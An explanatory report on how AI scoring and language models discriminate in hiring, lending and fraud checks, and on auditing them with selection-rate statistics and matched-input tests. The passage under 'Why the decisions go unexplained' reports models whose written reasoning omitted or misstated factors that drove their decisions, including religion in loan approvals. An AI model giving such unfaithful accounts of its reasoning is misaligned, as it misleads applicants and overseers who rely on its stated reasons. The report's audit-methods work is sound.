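# Reinforcement learning and output audits as remedies for biased AI decisions

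## How automated decisions come to discriminate, and the two remedies

Employers, banks, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to screen job applicants, score borrowers and decide who gets extra care. Such a system discriminates if it treats people worse because they belong to a protected group, meaning a group that shares a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. It can also discriminate by applying the same rule to everyone, if the rule harms one group more and nobody can justify the rule. Both can happen without a prejudiced programmer, because many systems learn from records of earlier decisions and tend to reproduce the faults in those decisions.

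One remedy people often propose is to audit the system's decisions after it makes them. Another is to retrain the system with feedback that rewards fairer decisions, which is a form of reinforcement learning. Both need a standard for what the correct decision would have been, and that standard usually comes from the same records that carried the bias.

### Scoring models and language models

A scoring model is a statistical program for a single task. Its developers collect past cases, each with inputs (such as income, years of experience or test results) and a label. The label is the recorded outcome or judgement that the model learns to predict, such as whether a borrower repaid or defaulted, or whether an applicant was admitted or turned down. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The organisation then accepts everyone whose score clears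 a threshold.

Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) describes an early case in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*. In the 1980s, a British medical school had far more applicants than places, so it developed a program to sort them, using admission files from earlier years as examples. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the earlier selectors had done so. A medical journal observed at the time that the program was merely reflecting bias "already in the system".

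A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has no such single purpose. It learns from large amounts of general text and then goes through post-training, further training that makes it a usable assistant. A recruiter gives it a résumé and a job description and asks it to assess the candidate. The employer does not have to supply past hiring decisions, so there may be no single set of labels that explains any bias in the assessments.

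Automated decisions can still be skewed. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) took 2,484 anonymised résumés and completed each one in twelve versions that differed only in signs of gender and of racial or ethnic group. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, acted as a recruiter and estimated a salary for each version. Its estimates averaged $899 higher for the male versions. Across five models and two recruiter roles, the male versions always had the higher mean, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Some of this gap comes from wording, as the female versions included descriptions such as "understanding" where the male ones had "technical". Where the researchers could detect a separate effect of name, honorific and pronouns, it made up roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

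The direction of such biases also changes from one model to the next, so a finding about one language model is weak evidence about its successor. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared fourteen language models as résumé screeners. OpenAI's models favoured White applicants by 2.12 percentage points in 2023 and Black applicants by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no significant gap in 2026.

A person often still signs off on the result, but this helps less than one might hope. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that staff may "rubber stamp" a computer's recommendation because they lack the time, context or skills to question it, or because following it reduces their responsibility. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés alongside a simulated AI with racial preferences and followed its recommendations up to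 90% of the time.

### Measuring unequal treatment

The simplest measure is the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who get the favourable decision. A bank that approves 300 of 1,000 applicants from some group has a selection rate of 30% for that group. (Dividing this by the rate of the most selected group gives the impact ratio, a common legal yardstick.)

The true positive rate counts only qualified people. Of the applicants who would in fact repay, what share does the bank approve? Write $G$ for the group, $Y=1$ for an applicant who is qualified and $\hat{Y}=1$ for an applicant whom the system accepts. Then

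$$\text{selection rate of } g = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=g)$$

$$\text{true positive rate of } g = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1,\, G=g)$$

The equal opportunity gap is the difference between two groups' true positive rates. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposes that this gap should be zero and raises two objections to the older idea of equal selection rates. First, selection rates can be equal even when a lender accepts qualified members of one group and unqualified members of the other. This can happen unintentionally if the developers have little data on one group. Second, if the groups differ in the share of members who would repay a loan, requiring equal selection rates rules out even a perfect predictor.

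Both complaints are fair, but the equal opportunity gap can be measured only if $Y$ is known. A selection rate can be computed from the decisions alone, while a true positive rate also requires knowing who was qualified. If past labels are the only evidence of that, errors in the labels become errors in the measurement. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, therefore consider comparing acceptance rates most useful in fields such as employment and credit, where reliable information about the truth is hard to get. They consider the equal opportunity gap most useful in fields such as healthcare, where a reasonably accurate record exists and a missed diagnosis does serious harm.

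The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) describes two theories of discrimination in American law. Disparate treatment is intentional harm because of race, sex or another forbidden ground. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral policy does disproportionate and unjustified harm to a group, whatever the intent. An employer who marks down applicants for being women commits disparate treatment. An employer who requires a test that fewer members of one group pass, and that has no reasonable relation to the job, risks liability for disparate impact under the US Supreme Court's 1971 ruling in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* A gap in selection rates can support a disparate-impact claim but does not settle it, because the harm must also be unjustified.

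Disparate-impact theory fits AI systems more naturally than a theory based on intent, because a statistical model has no intent in the ordinary sense. Federal agencies have been abandoning disparate-impact theory, although their actions do not repeal any statute. According to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026), the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on the subject.

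### How data come to carry bias

The most direct route to discrimination is label bias, which means labels that are systematically wrong to one group's disadvantage. Prejudiced judges are one cause. Another is that developers often cannot record what they care about, so they record something close to it. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* recounts the best-known example, which Obermeyer and colleagues uncovered. A widely used program selected patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs instead of their healthcare needs. Black patients had less access to care and so cost less, which led the program to underestimate how much care they needed. Obermeyer and colleagues noted that they had studied one algorithm at one medical centre. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives a hypothetical example from employment, in which a company defines a good employee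 as one who is rarely late. Poorer staff who live further out are delayed more by traffic jams and cancelled trains. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, the definition counts against them even if the punctuality records are accurate and they do better work.

Some outcomes are also never observed. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes consulting for a company that made very small loans and wanted to know whether a model could improve on its loan officers. If an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed which was right, but if the officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no repayment to record. Researchers call this problem selective labels, meaning that outcomes exist only for people who were accepted. A default costs the lender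 money and appears in its accounts, while a wrongful refusal mostly harms the applicant and is not recorded as a mistake. If past officers refused good borrowers from one group, the lender's data will not show that those refusals were wrong.

A proxy is an input, or a combination of inputs, from which someone could infer membership of a protected group. Deleting the protected trait from the data does not work because proxies for it remain in other columns. Hardt and colleagues call these "redundant encodings". Ceccon and colleagues measured how much of the trait remains by training a second model to guess it from the rest of the data. They scored the model by the probability that it ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The strength of proxies varied a good deal. The score for gender was 0.93 in a standard dataset on incomes. For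 ethnicity, it was 0.98 in a dataset on local crime rates but only 0.69 in one on reoffending.

Free text reveals even more. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 variants with no names but different languages, hobbies, volunteering and activities. The language models they tested inferred ethnicity almost perfectly, scoring between 0.925 and 0.997 on a scale where 1 means no errors. Removing hobbies, volunteering and activities made little difference to the score of one model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but removing languages as well lowered it from 0.97 to 0.13. Across the 18 models in the study, the hiring judgements favoured markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. The researchers deliberately chose stereotyped markers, so an ordinary résumé probably reveals less. But an employer can hardly remove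 every language and hobby, and some of them matter for the job.

Deletion also leaves no record of who belongs to which group, so nobody can compute a selection rate by group and the employer has no way to notice the problem. It doesn't fix wrong labels either. A model trained on healthcare costs when the aim was to predict need will still learn to predict costs, even if it never sees group membership.

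The remaining source, too few examples, gets the most attention but may deserve less. The usual argument is that a model with little data on a group will make more errors about its members. Ceccon and colleagues tested this by removing members of the disadvantaged group from the training data while keeping them in the test data. In most of their eight comparisons, the equal opportunity gap barely changed, even when they removed the whole group. The largest increase was for gender in the income dataset, from 0.08 to 0.21, and it appeared only when no women were left in the training data. They concluded that wrong labels combined with strong proxies do far more damage. However, their test data were random samples of the original datasets, which may also contain wrong labels.

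### Why the decisions go unexplained

A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination usually has no way to check. Zuiderveen Borgesius calls AI systems "black boxes" because the person affected often cannot learn why the system decided as it did. The organisation using the system may not know either, as it may have bought it from a vendor who made the important design choices. Hardt and colleagues point out that the formula behind a score and the data behind the formula are often not public. Even full access would not provide a reason that a person could read and dispute when the model combines hundreds of inputs.

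Language models can write down their reasoning, but that reasoning can omit factors that affect their decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested for such omissions. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, received pairs of synthetic loan applications with the same financial details but a different sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision differed within a pair, it cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair, it described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern for one applicant and as outweighed by creditworthiness for the other. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that models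 making hiring decisions inferred applicants' backgrounds from cues such as college affiliation, and that their written reasoning did not reveal the resulting bias.

The reason a model gives for its answer may not describe how it reached that answer, so it needs to be examined like any other output.

### Output audits and reinforcement learning

An output audit checks for unequal treatment using only a system's inputs and decisions, so it doesn't need an explanation of how the system reached them. This suits auditors' typical position. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes them as able to see applicants' data, group membership and results, but not the scoring function. Auditors can compare past decisions across groups. They can also run a matched-input test, much as Keita and colleagues did, by submitting two versions of an applicant's file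 that differ only in the signs of group membership and comparing the answers.

Comparing recorded results across groups cannot always show whether a system is fair, even with more data. Hardt and colleagues proved that two systems can produce identical statistics on decisions, outcomes and group membership even though most people would call only one of them fair. No test that uses only those statistics can distinguish the two. Ferrara gives a related case, in which a model favours a group on one input and penalises it on another. The two effects cancel, so the selection rates look fine even though members of the group face a different rule from everyone else.

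An audit, of course, changes nothing by itself. Retraining does, and reinforcement learning is the form of it at issue here. A scoring model in ordinary training sees the right answer (or what the records give as the right answer) for every case and learns to copy it. In reinforcement learning the system instead tries something and gets a score. What it does is the action: approve or decline, or, for a language model, the whole of a written answer. The score is the reward. The policy is the system's rule for choosing, which gives the probability of each action for each file. Training adjusts the policy $\pi$ to make the average reward as high as possible:

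$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,a)\,], \qquad a \text{ drawn from } \pi(\cdot \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the file, $a$ the action and $r$ the reward.

Suppose a lender's policy approves a certain kind of borderline application 60% of the time. The reward is +1 if the borrower repays, −4 if the borrower defaults and 0 if the lender declines. When an approved borrower repays, training slightly raises the approval rate for this and similar applications, and when one defaults, training lowers it by more. If the chance of repayment is $p$, the average reward for approving is $p - 4(1-p)$, which is positive only when $p$ exceeds 80%. Over many loans, the policy should drift towards approving applications above that threshold and declining those below it.

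Fairness plays no part in this procedure unless somebody includes it in the reward. The reward can come from people who rate the system's answers, from a reward model (a second model that stands in for such raters) or from measured outcomes such as repayment. This report calls training with any of these rewards "feedback training". Each source can bring back an old problem. Raters may share the prejudices of the managers whose decisions needed correcting. Repayment is more objective, but a lender can't observe it for applicants it declines. To learn about them, the lender has to use exploration, which means accepting some uncertain cases to see how they turn out.

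### A worked example

A hypothetical employer illustrates the difficulty an auditor faces. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and 500 in each group are qualified. Past managers marked 100 of B's qualified applicants as unsuitable but judged everyone else correctly, so they approved 500 applicants from A and 400 from B. The employer trains a model on the managers' judgements, and the model copies them exactly.

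| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In fact qualified | 500 | 500 |
| Suitable according to past managers | 500 | 400 |
| Selected by the model | 500 | 400 |

A real model would copy managers' decisions less exactly, and real managers would accept some unqualified people as well as reject some qualified ones. The employer's files would contain every row of this table except the one showing who is actually qualified.

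## Auditing the record of past decisions

An auditor usually starts with decisions the system has already made. This requires a file with one row for each application, giving the position, the decision and the applicant's group. Once that file exists, the arithmetic takes minutes. Most of the difficulty is in obtaining the group data and deciding which applications to count together.

### Getting the records

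In the United States, the usual method comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the version in the regulations of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), employers should keep records of how each selection procedure affects people by sex and by race or ethnic group. Employers with many applicants may keep these records for a sample. If an employer keeps no records and has fewer members of a group on its staff than the labour market would suggest, agencies may infer that its selection process has an "adverse impact", meaning a gap in selection rates that the employer has to justify.

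The EEOC's plan to withdraw these guidelines had a target date of November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The withdrawal would not change how other agencies apply them. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) had concluded in June that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of federal employment law. Employers would still be liable for disparate impact, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out, and the statistics work just as well without the guidelines. But the data may become harder to get, because the EEOC has voted to propose ending the rule that employers report workforce demographics, as described in Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*.

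### Choosing which decisions to count together

The auditor next has to choose whether to analyze the decisions for a single position, all of one employer's decisions, or all the decisions that pass through one vendor's software, and this choice can reverse the audit's result.

Suppose a vendor's tool recommends 60% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants for warehouse jobs, and does the opposite for finance jobs. If each group's applicants are split evenly between the two kinds of job, both groups have an overall selection rate of 50%, and an audit of the vendor finds no disparity. An audit of the finance jobs alone finds an impact ratio of 0.67. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) makes the same point with warehouse and finance jobs.

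Pooling can also create a gap that doesn't exist in any individual position. For example, one job might accept 60% of applicants from each group and another 20%. If 800 of group A's 1,000 applicants apply for the easier job, 800 of group B's 1,000 apply for the harder one, and the rest of each group apply for the other job, the overall selection rates are 52% for group A and 28% for group B. The pooled impact ratio is then 0.54.

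Under the federal guidelines, if the whole selection process for a job shows no adverse impact, agencies will usually not ask the employer to examine the parts of that process separately. An AI screening program could therefore turn away too many women and go unexamined if later interviewers favoured women.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, argue that an audit of a vendor should test each position separately, since the federal standard was designed to show whether one employer discriminates. Their recommendation may conflict with official guidance on New York City's audit law, whose worked example appears to merge data from different employers. The case for testing positions separately is strong, since someone who applies for one job does not benefit from more favorable results for other jobs. The drawback is that each position has far fewer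 applicants than the vendor as a whole.

### The four-fifths rule and the z-test

Once the unit is settled, the auditor computes each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If group A has the highest rate, $s_A$, then a group B with selection rate $s_B$ has an impact ratio of $s_B/s_A$.

Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but not a higher ratio. A ratio above 0.8 can still count as evidence if the difference is both statistically and practically significant, and one below 0.8 may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant.

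Statistical significance is a matter of whether chance could easily have produced the gap. DCI Consulting Group (2010) names two tests as the most common in this field, the z-test and Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples because it computes the probability exactly instead of approximating it. The z-test first pools the two groups to get a single selection rate $\hat{p}$, as if group membership made no difference. With $n_A$ and $n_B$ applicants,

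$$\hat{p} = \frac{n_A s_A + n_B s_B}{n_A + n_B}$$

It then divides the observed gap by the amount of random variation to expect at that pooled rate:

$$z = \frac{s_B - s_A}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}}$$

If the system really selected both groups at the same rate, $z$ would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time. Auditors conventionally call a gap significant when $z$ falls outside that range.

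The hypothetical employer from the previous section selected 500 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 400 of 1,000 from group B. The impact ratio is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. The pooled rate is 900/2,000 = 0.45, so

$$z = \frac{0.40 - 0.50}{\sqrt{0.45 \times 0.55 \times \left(\frac{1}{1000}+\frac{1}{1000}\right)}} \approx -4.5$$

Chance alone would produce a gap this large about seven times in a million. But the tool passes the four-fifths rule because its ratio, 0.80, is not below 0.8. One more rejection in group B would have lowered the ratio to 0.798, and the tool would have failed.

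That is too much to rest on one applicant. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 0.73 to 0.88, so the same model could easily fall on the other side of the 0.8 threshold with another 2,000 applicants. The exception for smaller gaps would let an investigator pursue this employer anyway. But an auditor who follows Bommasani and colleagues would require both a significant gap and a ratio below 0.8, and so would record no adverse impact even though the employer wrongly rejected 100 people.

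Significance alone is not enough, because with enough data the z-test flags gaps that hardly matter. If a system selected 50% of 100,000 people in one group and 49.5% of 100,000 in another, $z$ would be below −2 even though the impact ratio would be 0.99. The four-fifths rule sets a crude minimum size for the gap.

Using the ratio alone is worse, at least for small groups. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, written soon after the rule appeared, showed that it can produce large errors of both kinds, flagging fair procedures and missing unfair ones. In a rough calculation with 30 applicants per group, if a system selects half of each group in the long run, about one audit in five would still find group B's selection rate below four fifths of group A's. If group B's true rate were 35% instead, for a true ratio of 0.7, about a third of audits would find a ratio of 0.8 or more and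 pass the system.

### How many applicants an audit needs

The usual way to plan an audit is to pick a gap that would matter and ask how many people it takes to detect it reliably. "Reliably" conventionally means 80% power, or four chances in five that the test comes out significant if the gap is real. For true selection rates $p_A$ and $p_B$ and groups of equal size, the number needed in each group is approximately

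$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,[\,p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)\,]}{(p_A - p_B)^2}$$

where 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. For rates of 0.5 and 0.4, this gives $7.84 \times 0.49 / 0.01$, or about 385 people per group. Halving the gap to five percentage points roughly quadruples the requirement, to about 1,560.

Audits often use much less data. Bommasani and colleagues, citing EEOC guidance, tested positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. Even with 30 people in each group, an audit would detect a difference between selection rates of 0.5 and 0.4 only about 12% of the time. With 15 of the 30 people in group A selected, the difference would be significant under the z-test only if the tool selected 7 or fewer from group B, an impact ratio below one half. Increasing group A to 1,000 people while keeping group B at 30 would raise the chance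 of detection only to about 19%.

So passing an audit means very little when a position has few applicants. An auditor can collect data for longer or use evidence from another user of the same procedure, which the federal guidelines allow if that user applied it in the same way in similar circumstances. Both approaches pool data, with the risks described above, and the vendor may have changed its model in the meantime.

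An auditor who can submit new cases to the system can also choose the cases that reveal most. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) describes estimating gaps between groups directly from a sample as about as demanding as learning the model from scratch. It proposes an algorithm that uses earlier answers to pick its queries and also identifies the kinds of applicant for whom the gap is largest. The algorithm still needs a pool of realistic applications, because the size of a gap depends on who applies. An auditor who has only the file of past decisions can't use it.

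Testing many positions creates the opposite problem, too many false alarms. If an auditor tests 772 positions at the 5% level, about 39 will show a significant gap in either direction even if the system treats everyone alike. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 772 tests, the resulting threshold is so strict that it would miss many real gaps.

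The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient. It ranks the $m$ tests by p-value, the probability that chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, starting with the smallest. It then finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

and treats the first $k$ gaps as real. This aims to keep false alarms to at most 5% of the flagged cases on average, instead of trying to prevent even one.

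### What position-by-position testing found at one vendor

Outside researchers rarely see a vendor's decisions. Bommasani and colleagues obtained them from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants by having them play online games. The data cover December 2018 to December 2022 and contain 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The researchers' agreement with pymetrics let the company remove confidential information but gave it no veto over the findings.

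The games measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model recommends applicants who score above 0.5, which is about 58% of them. The researchers treat the rest as rejected because a position attracts 2,404 applications on average and managers are unlikely to read the ones not recommended. The model predicts whether an applicant resembles the employees whom the employer picked as examples, so any bias in who already holds the job could pass into the model.

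Across all positions, the model recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is therefore 0.90. Another aggregate in the paper, which averages over positions, gives 0.84. Every group passes on either calculation, as researchers from pymetrics had reported earlier.

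The results changed when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately and required both a ratio below 0.8 and a z-test that was significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

| Group | Positions tested | With adverse impact | Share of positions | Share of the group's applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 | 10.62% | 25.87% |
| Asian | 883 | 47 | 5.32% | 14.74% |
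| Hispanic | 748 | 6 | 0.80% | 1.56% |
| White | 877 | 4 | 0.46% | 0.82% |

The figures in the last column are larger than those in the column before it because the flagged positions attracted more applications than most. For Black applicants, the last column represents 39,986 applications, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one flagged position. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions as often as they recommended the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

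Without the correction for multiple tests, the number of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants rises from 82 to 136, or 17.6%. The researchers note that the higher figure may matter just as much in practice, because the EEOC can investigate one employer without testing hundreds.

Results also varied by occupation. After correction, 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions had adverse impact on Black applicants, compared with 3.1% of sales positions. Merging positions into broad occupations hid almost all of this adverse impact. Only architecture and engineering still had ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and those figures cover at most ten positions. Seventeen positions, or 1.75% of those tested, had adverse impact on women.

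These findings are awkward because pymetrics says it works to remove bias from every model it builds. In a study the company funded, outside researchers had inspected seven of its models and confirmed that training included a constraint against adverse impact. The games also contain none of the names or activities that reveal race in a résumé. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics developed its models, so they can't say why the constraint fell short. One plausible reason is that the applicants for a given job differ from the people whose results pymetrics used to check the model. If so, checking a model for fairness before release is a poor substitute for checking it on real applicants.

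The study's main weakness is missing data, since only 40.2% of applicants reported their race. The researchers expect this to make their totals too low, because they could not count affected applicants who did not report their race and had to leave out positions where too few did. The small samples also suggest that the totals are too low. Black applicants who reported their race submitted roughly 155,000 applications, fewer than 90 per position on average. With so few applications, an audit would miss a gap between rates of 50% and 40% more often than it would detect it.

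Two other effects could distort the measured gaps. People who report their race may perform differently in the games from those who don't, which could widen or narrow the gaps. And where few people apply, only an unusually large gap reaches statistical significance, so the gaps observed at flagged positions are probably somewhat larger than the true ones, and the estimate of about 40,000 lost recommendations is probably somewhat too high. Neither effect seems likely to account for the difference between the 82 positions flagged for Black applicants and the 4 flagged for White applicants.

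The results also come from one vendor's games and may not carry over to résumé screening or language models. Bommasani and colleagues do not know how employers used the recommendations in making their final choices.

Counting results by position can miss people who are rejected everywhere, which may happen if many employers use similar models. In the same study, 10% of people who applied to four pymetrics positions got no recommendation. As a rough estimate, four independent decisions at the average rejection rate would reject only about 3% of people every time. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rejection rate and found more blanket rejections than independent decisions would produce, however many positions people applied to. In an earlier experiment, researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, and the rate of blanket rejection was close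 to what independent decisions would produce.

Part of the overlap arises because employers shared 42 of the models outright and pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days. To test whether the rejected people were simply unsuitable, the researchers had pymetrics score 939 applicants on 495 models. Each received at least 52 recommendations. But if those people applied only to jobs linked to their earlier ones by shared applicants, they would need 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. Auditing positions separately can't detect this pattern, and neither can comparing selection rates by group, because the pattern need not follow any protected trait.

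### Auditing without group data

In Europe, auditors often have no group data. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) explains that EU privacy law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, religion and health. The EU's AI Act allows an exception where such data are strictly necessary to detect bias, but it remains unclear how the two laws interact.

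From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, checked whether students who received a grant for living away from their parents really did so. A simple set of rules, with no machine learning, gave each student a risk score from 0 to 180 based on education type, age and distance from the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those who lived close to their parents scored higher. A score of 60 or more meant "high risk". Staff used the risk categories to help decide whom to investigate. DUO did not record students' migration background, as Privacy-Web notes, and the problem went unnoticed for more than a decade.

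The first sign came in 2023, when journalists reported that 367 of the 376 students (97.6%) whom a group of lawyers had defended against DUO had a migration background, according to Algorithm Audit, the Dutch organisation that DUO then hired to investigate. This percentage is not a selection rate, because it covers only students who found one of these lawyers and does not account for how many students of each background DUO had not selected.

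The accountancy firm PwC used neighbourhoods as a substitute for individual data on migration background. It found it plausible that DUO had checked students from areas with many residents of migrant background more often than their risk scores warranted. The Dutch government concluded from this that the process had discriminated indirectly, and apologised. Neighbourhood is an imprecise measure, since the students DUO checked might not be the ones with a migration background, but in this case it correctly indicated bias.

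Better evidence came when Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied counts of students by origin. It rounded these to the nearest ten and released nothing on groups smaller than ten, so nobody at DUO learned any individual's background. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reported that the rules gave the high-risk label to students of non-European background twice as often as to students of Dutch descent. Staff widened the gap when they chose whom to visit at home, and an audit of the scores alone would have missed most of the resulting difference. According to Ad Valvas, staff selected students with a migration background for these visits 6.2 times as often as other students, and 1.8 times as often even among students whom the rules had rated low risk.

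Holstege and colleagues then asked what an auditor could have found without those counts. Their tool starts with all students in one cluster. At each step it takes the cluster in which the outcome (here, a high-risk label) varies most and splits it in two by the students' characteristics. It stops when further splits would make the clusters too small. A search for uneven clusters will always find some by chance, so the researchers build the clusters on 80% of the data and test the differences on the other 20%, with a Bonferroni correction.

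The tool grouped 214,599 students from 2014 into three clusters. The researchers then used the official counts to estimate how many students in each cluster had a non-European migration background.

| Cluster | Students | Labelled high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly vocational, living closer to parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |
| Mostly higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
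| University only, living far from parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |

The two right-hand columns rise together, which is encouraging for the method, but the tool split students by education, age and distance, the same three inputs that DUO's rules used. It was almost bound to find that young vocational students living near their parents had high scores, which anyone could have learned by reading the rules. The connection with migration background came entirely from the official counts. Holstege and colleagues say that they used those counts only to validate the clusters and that the tool cannot establish discrimination by itself. The tool would probably be more useful on a model with hundreds of inputs, where nobody knows in advance which combinations do badly.

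Cluster averages can also understate a gap. If background made no difference to the risk label within a cluster, the table would imply a high-risk rate of about 28% for students with a non-European background and 18% for everyone else. The first rate is 1.5 times the second, whereas the direct comparison found it was about twice as high. The two comparisons don't use identical groups, but a correlation between background and risk scores within each cluster probably explains some of the difference.

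The same figures pass the four-fifths rule, which compares rates of favourable outcomes. Here the favourable outcome is avoiding the high-risk label, which about 72% of students with a non-European background and 82% of the others did. The ratio is 0.88, above the 0.8 threshold. When a penalty is rare, most people in every group avoid it, so the ratio stays near 1 even if one group receives the penalty several times as often. Auditors of fraud checks should compare the rates of the penalty itself.

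### Merit and cause

Selection rates don't show how many applicants in each group were qualified. In the worked example, the auditor sees that the model selected 400 people from group B. If B had only 400 qualified applicants, the model found all of them and the two groups' true positive rates are equal. If B had 500, as the example assumes, the model missed a fifth of them. The file, the impact ratio of 0.80 and the $z$ of −4.5 are the same in both cases.

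More data from the same process may not show whether its decisions were biased. Bommasani and colleagues had four million decisions but no independent measure of who would have done the job well. Of the 298,882 students in the two years that Holstege and colleagues studied, DUO knew the true living arrangements of only 3,179, whom its staff had reviewed by hand. Comparing applicants with similar recorded qualifications is better than comparing raw rates, but the result still depends on the quality of the records.

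The cause of a gap is just as hard to determine from the file. The tool may penalise signs of group membership, or something that is merely more common in the group, such as a career break. The applicants may also differ between groups. The federal guidelines mention an employer whose special recruiting draws an unusual pool of minority or female candidates. Such an employer's impact ratio could fall because it had encouraged more people to apply, even if the tool had not changed.

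The distinction matters more in American law than it did a year ago. In the Justice Department's view, people who bring a disparate-impact claim must show that the specific hiring practice caused the unequal outcome and identify an alternative that would serve the employer equally well with less inequality. Bommasani and colleagues could not say whether such an alternative existed for any of the positions they flagged. A record of past decisions can justify an investigation, but an investigator who wants to learn whether signs of group membership affected a decision has to change those signs and resubmit the otherwise identical application.

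## Testing individual decisions with altered inputs

Researchers ran matched-input tests, in which only the signs of group membership change, on human employers long before they ran them on AI. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) trace the method back at least fifty years, to studies of discrimination in jobs, housing and other areas. In the best-known experiment, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés under distinctively White or distinctively Black names. Résumés with White names got 50% more callbacks, a gap that *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* puts at about 3.2 percentage points. Keita and colleagues note that in a later experiment, with 83,000 applications to large American companies, distinctively Black names lowered the contact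 rate by 2.1 percentage points.

These experiments could measure only averages. An employer who received the same résumé twice under two names would probably notice, so the researchers had to compare responses across many applications. An AI system normally handles each request separately, so an auditor can submit both versions and compare its decisions on two applicants who differ only in name.

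### Running the test

Auditors start with real files if they are available. Gaebler and colleagues used a public records request to get applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, and kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded interview. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of two genders and four racial or ethnic groups.

Changing the name is not enough, because other details can contradict it. The researchers also changed titles and pronouns, removed mentions of a husband or of being a mother, and replaced each applicant's college with one of three comparable Texas universities, chosen at random. They used voter records to pick twenty names strongly associated with each group.

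The next step is to check that the system detects the new signals, since a model that treats all versions alike may have missed them. Gaebler and colleagues asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender, and in most cases more than 90% of the answers matched the intended group. In the study by Keita and colleagues, the models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the White versions only 8%, mostly because the models answered that they could not tell. Any gap between White and Black versions in that study therefore partly reflects how much more strongly the Black versions signaled race.

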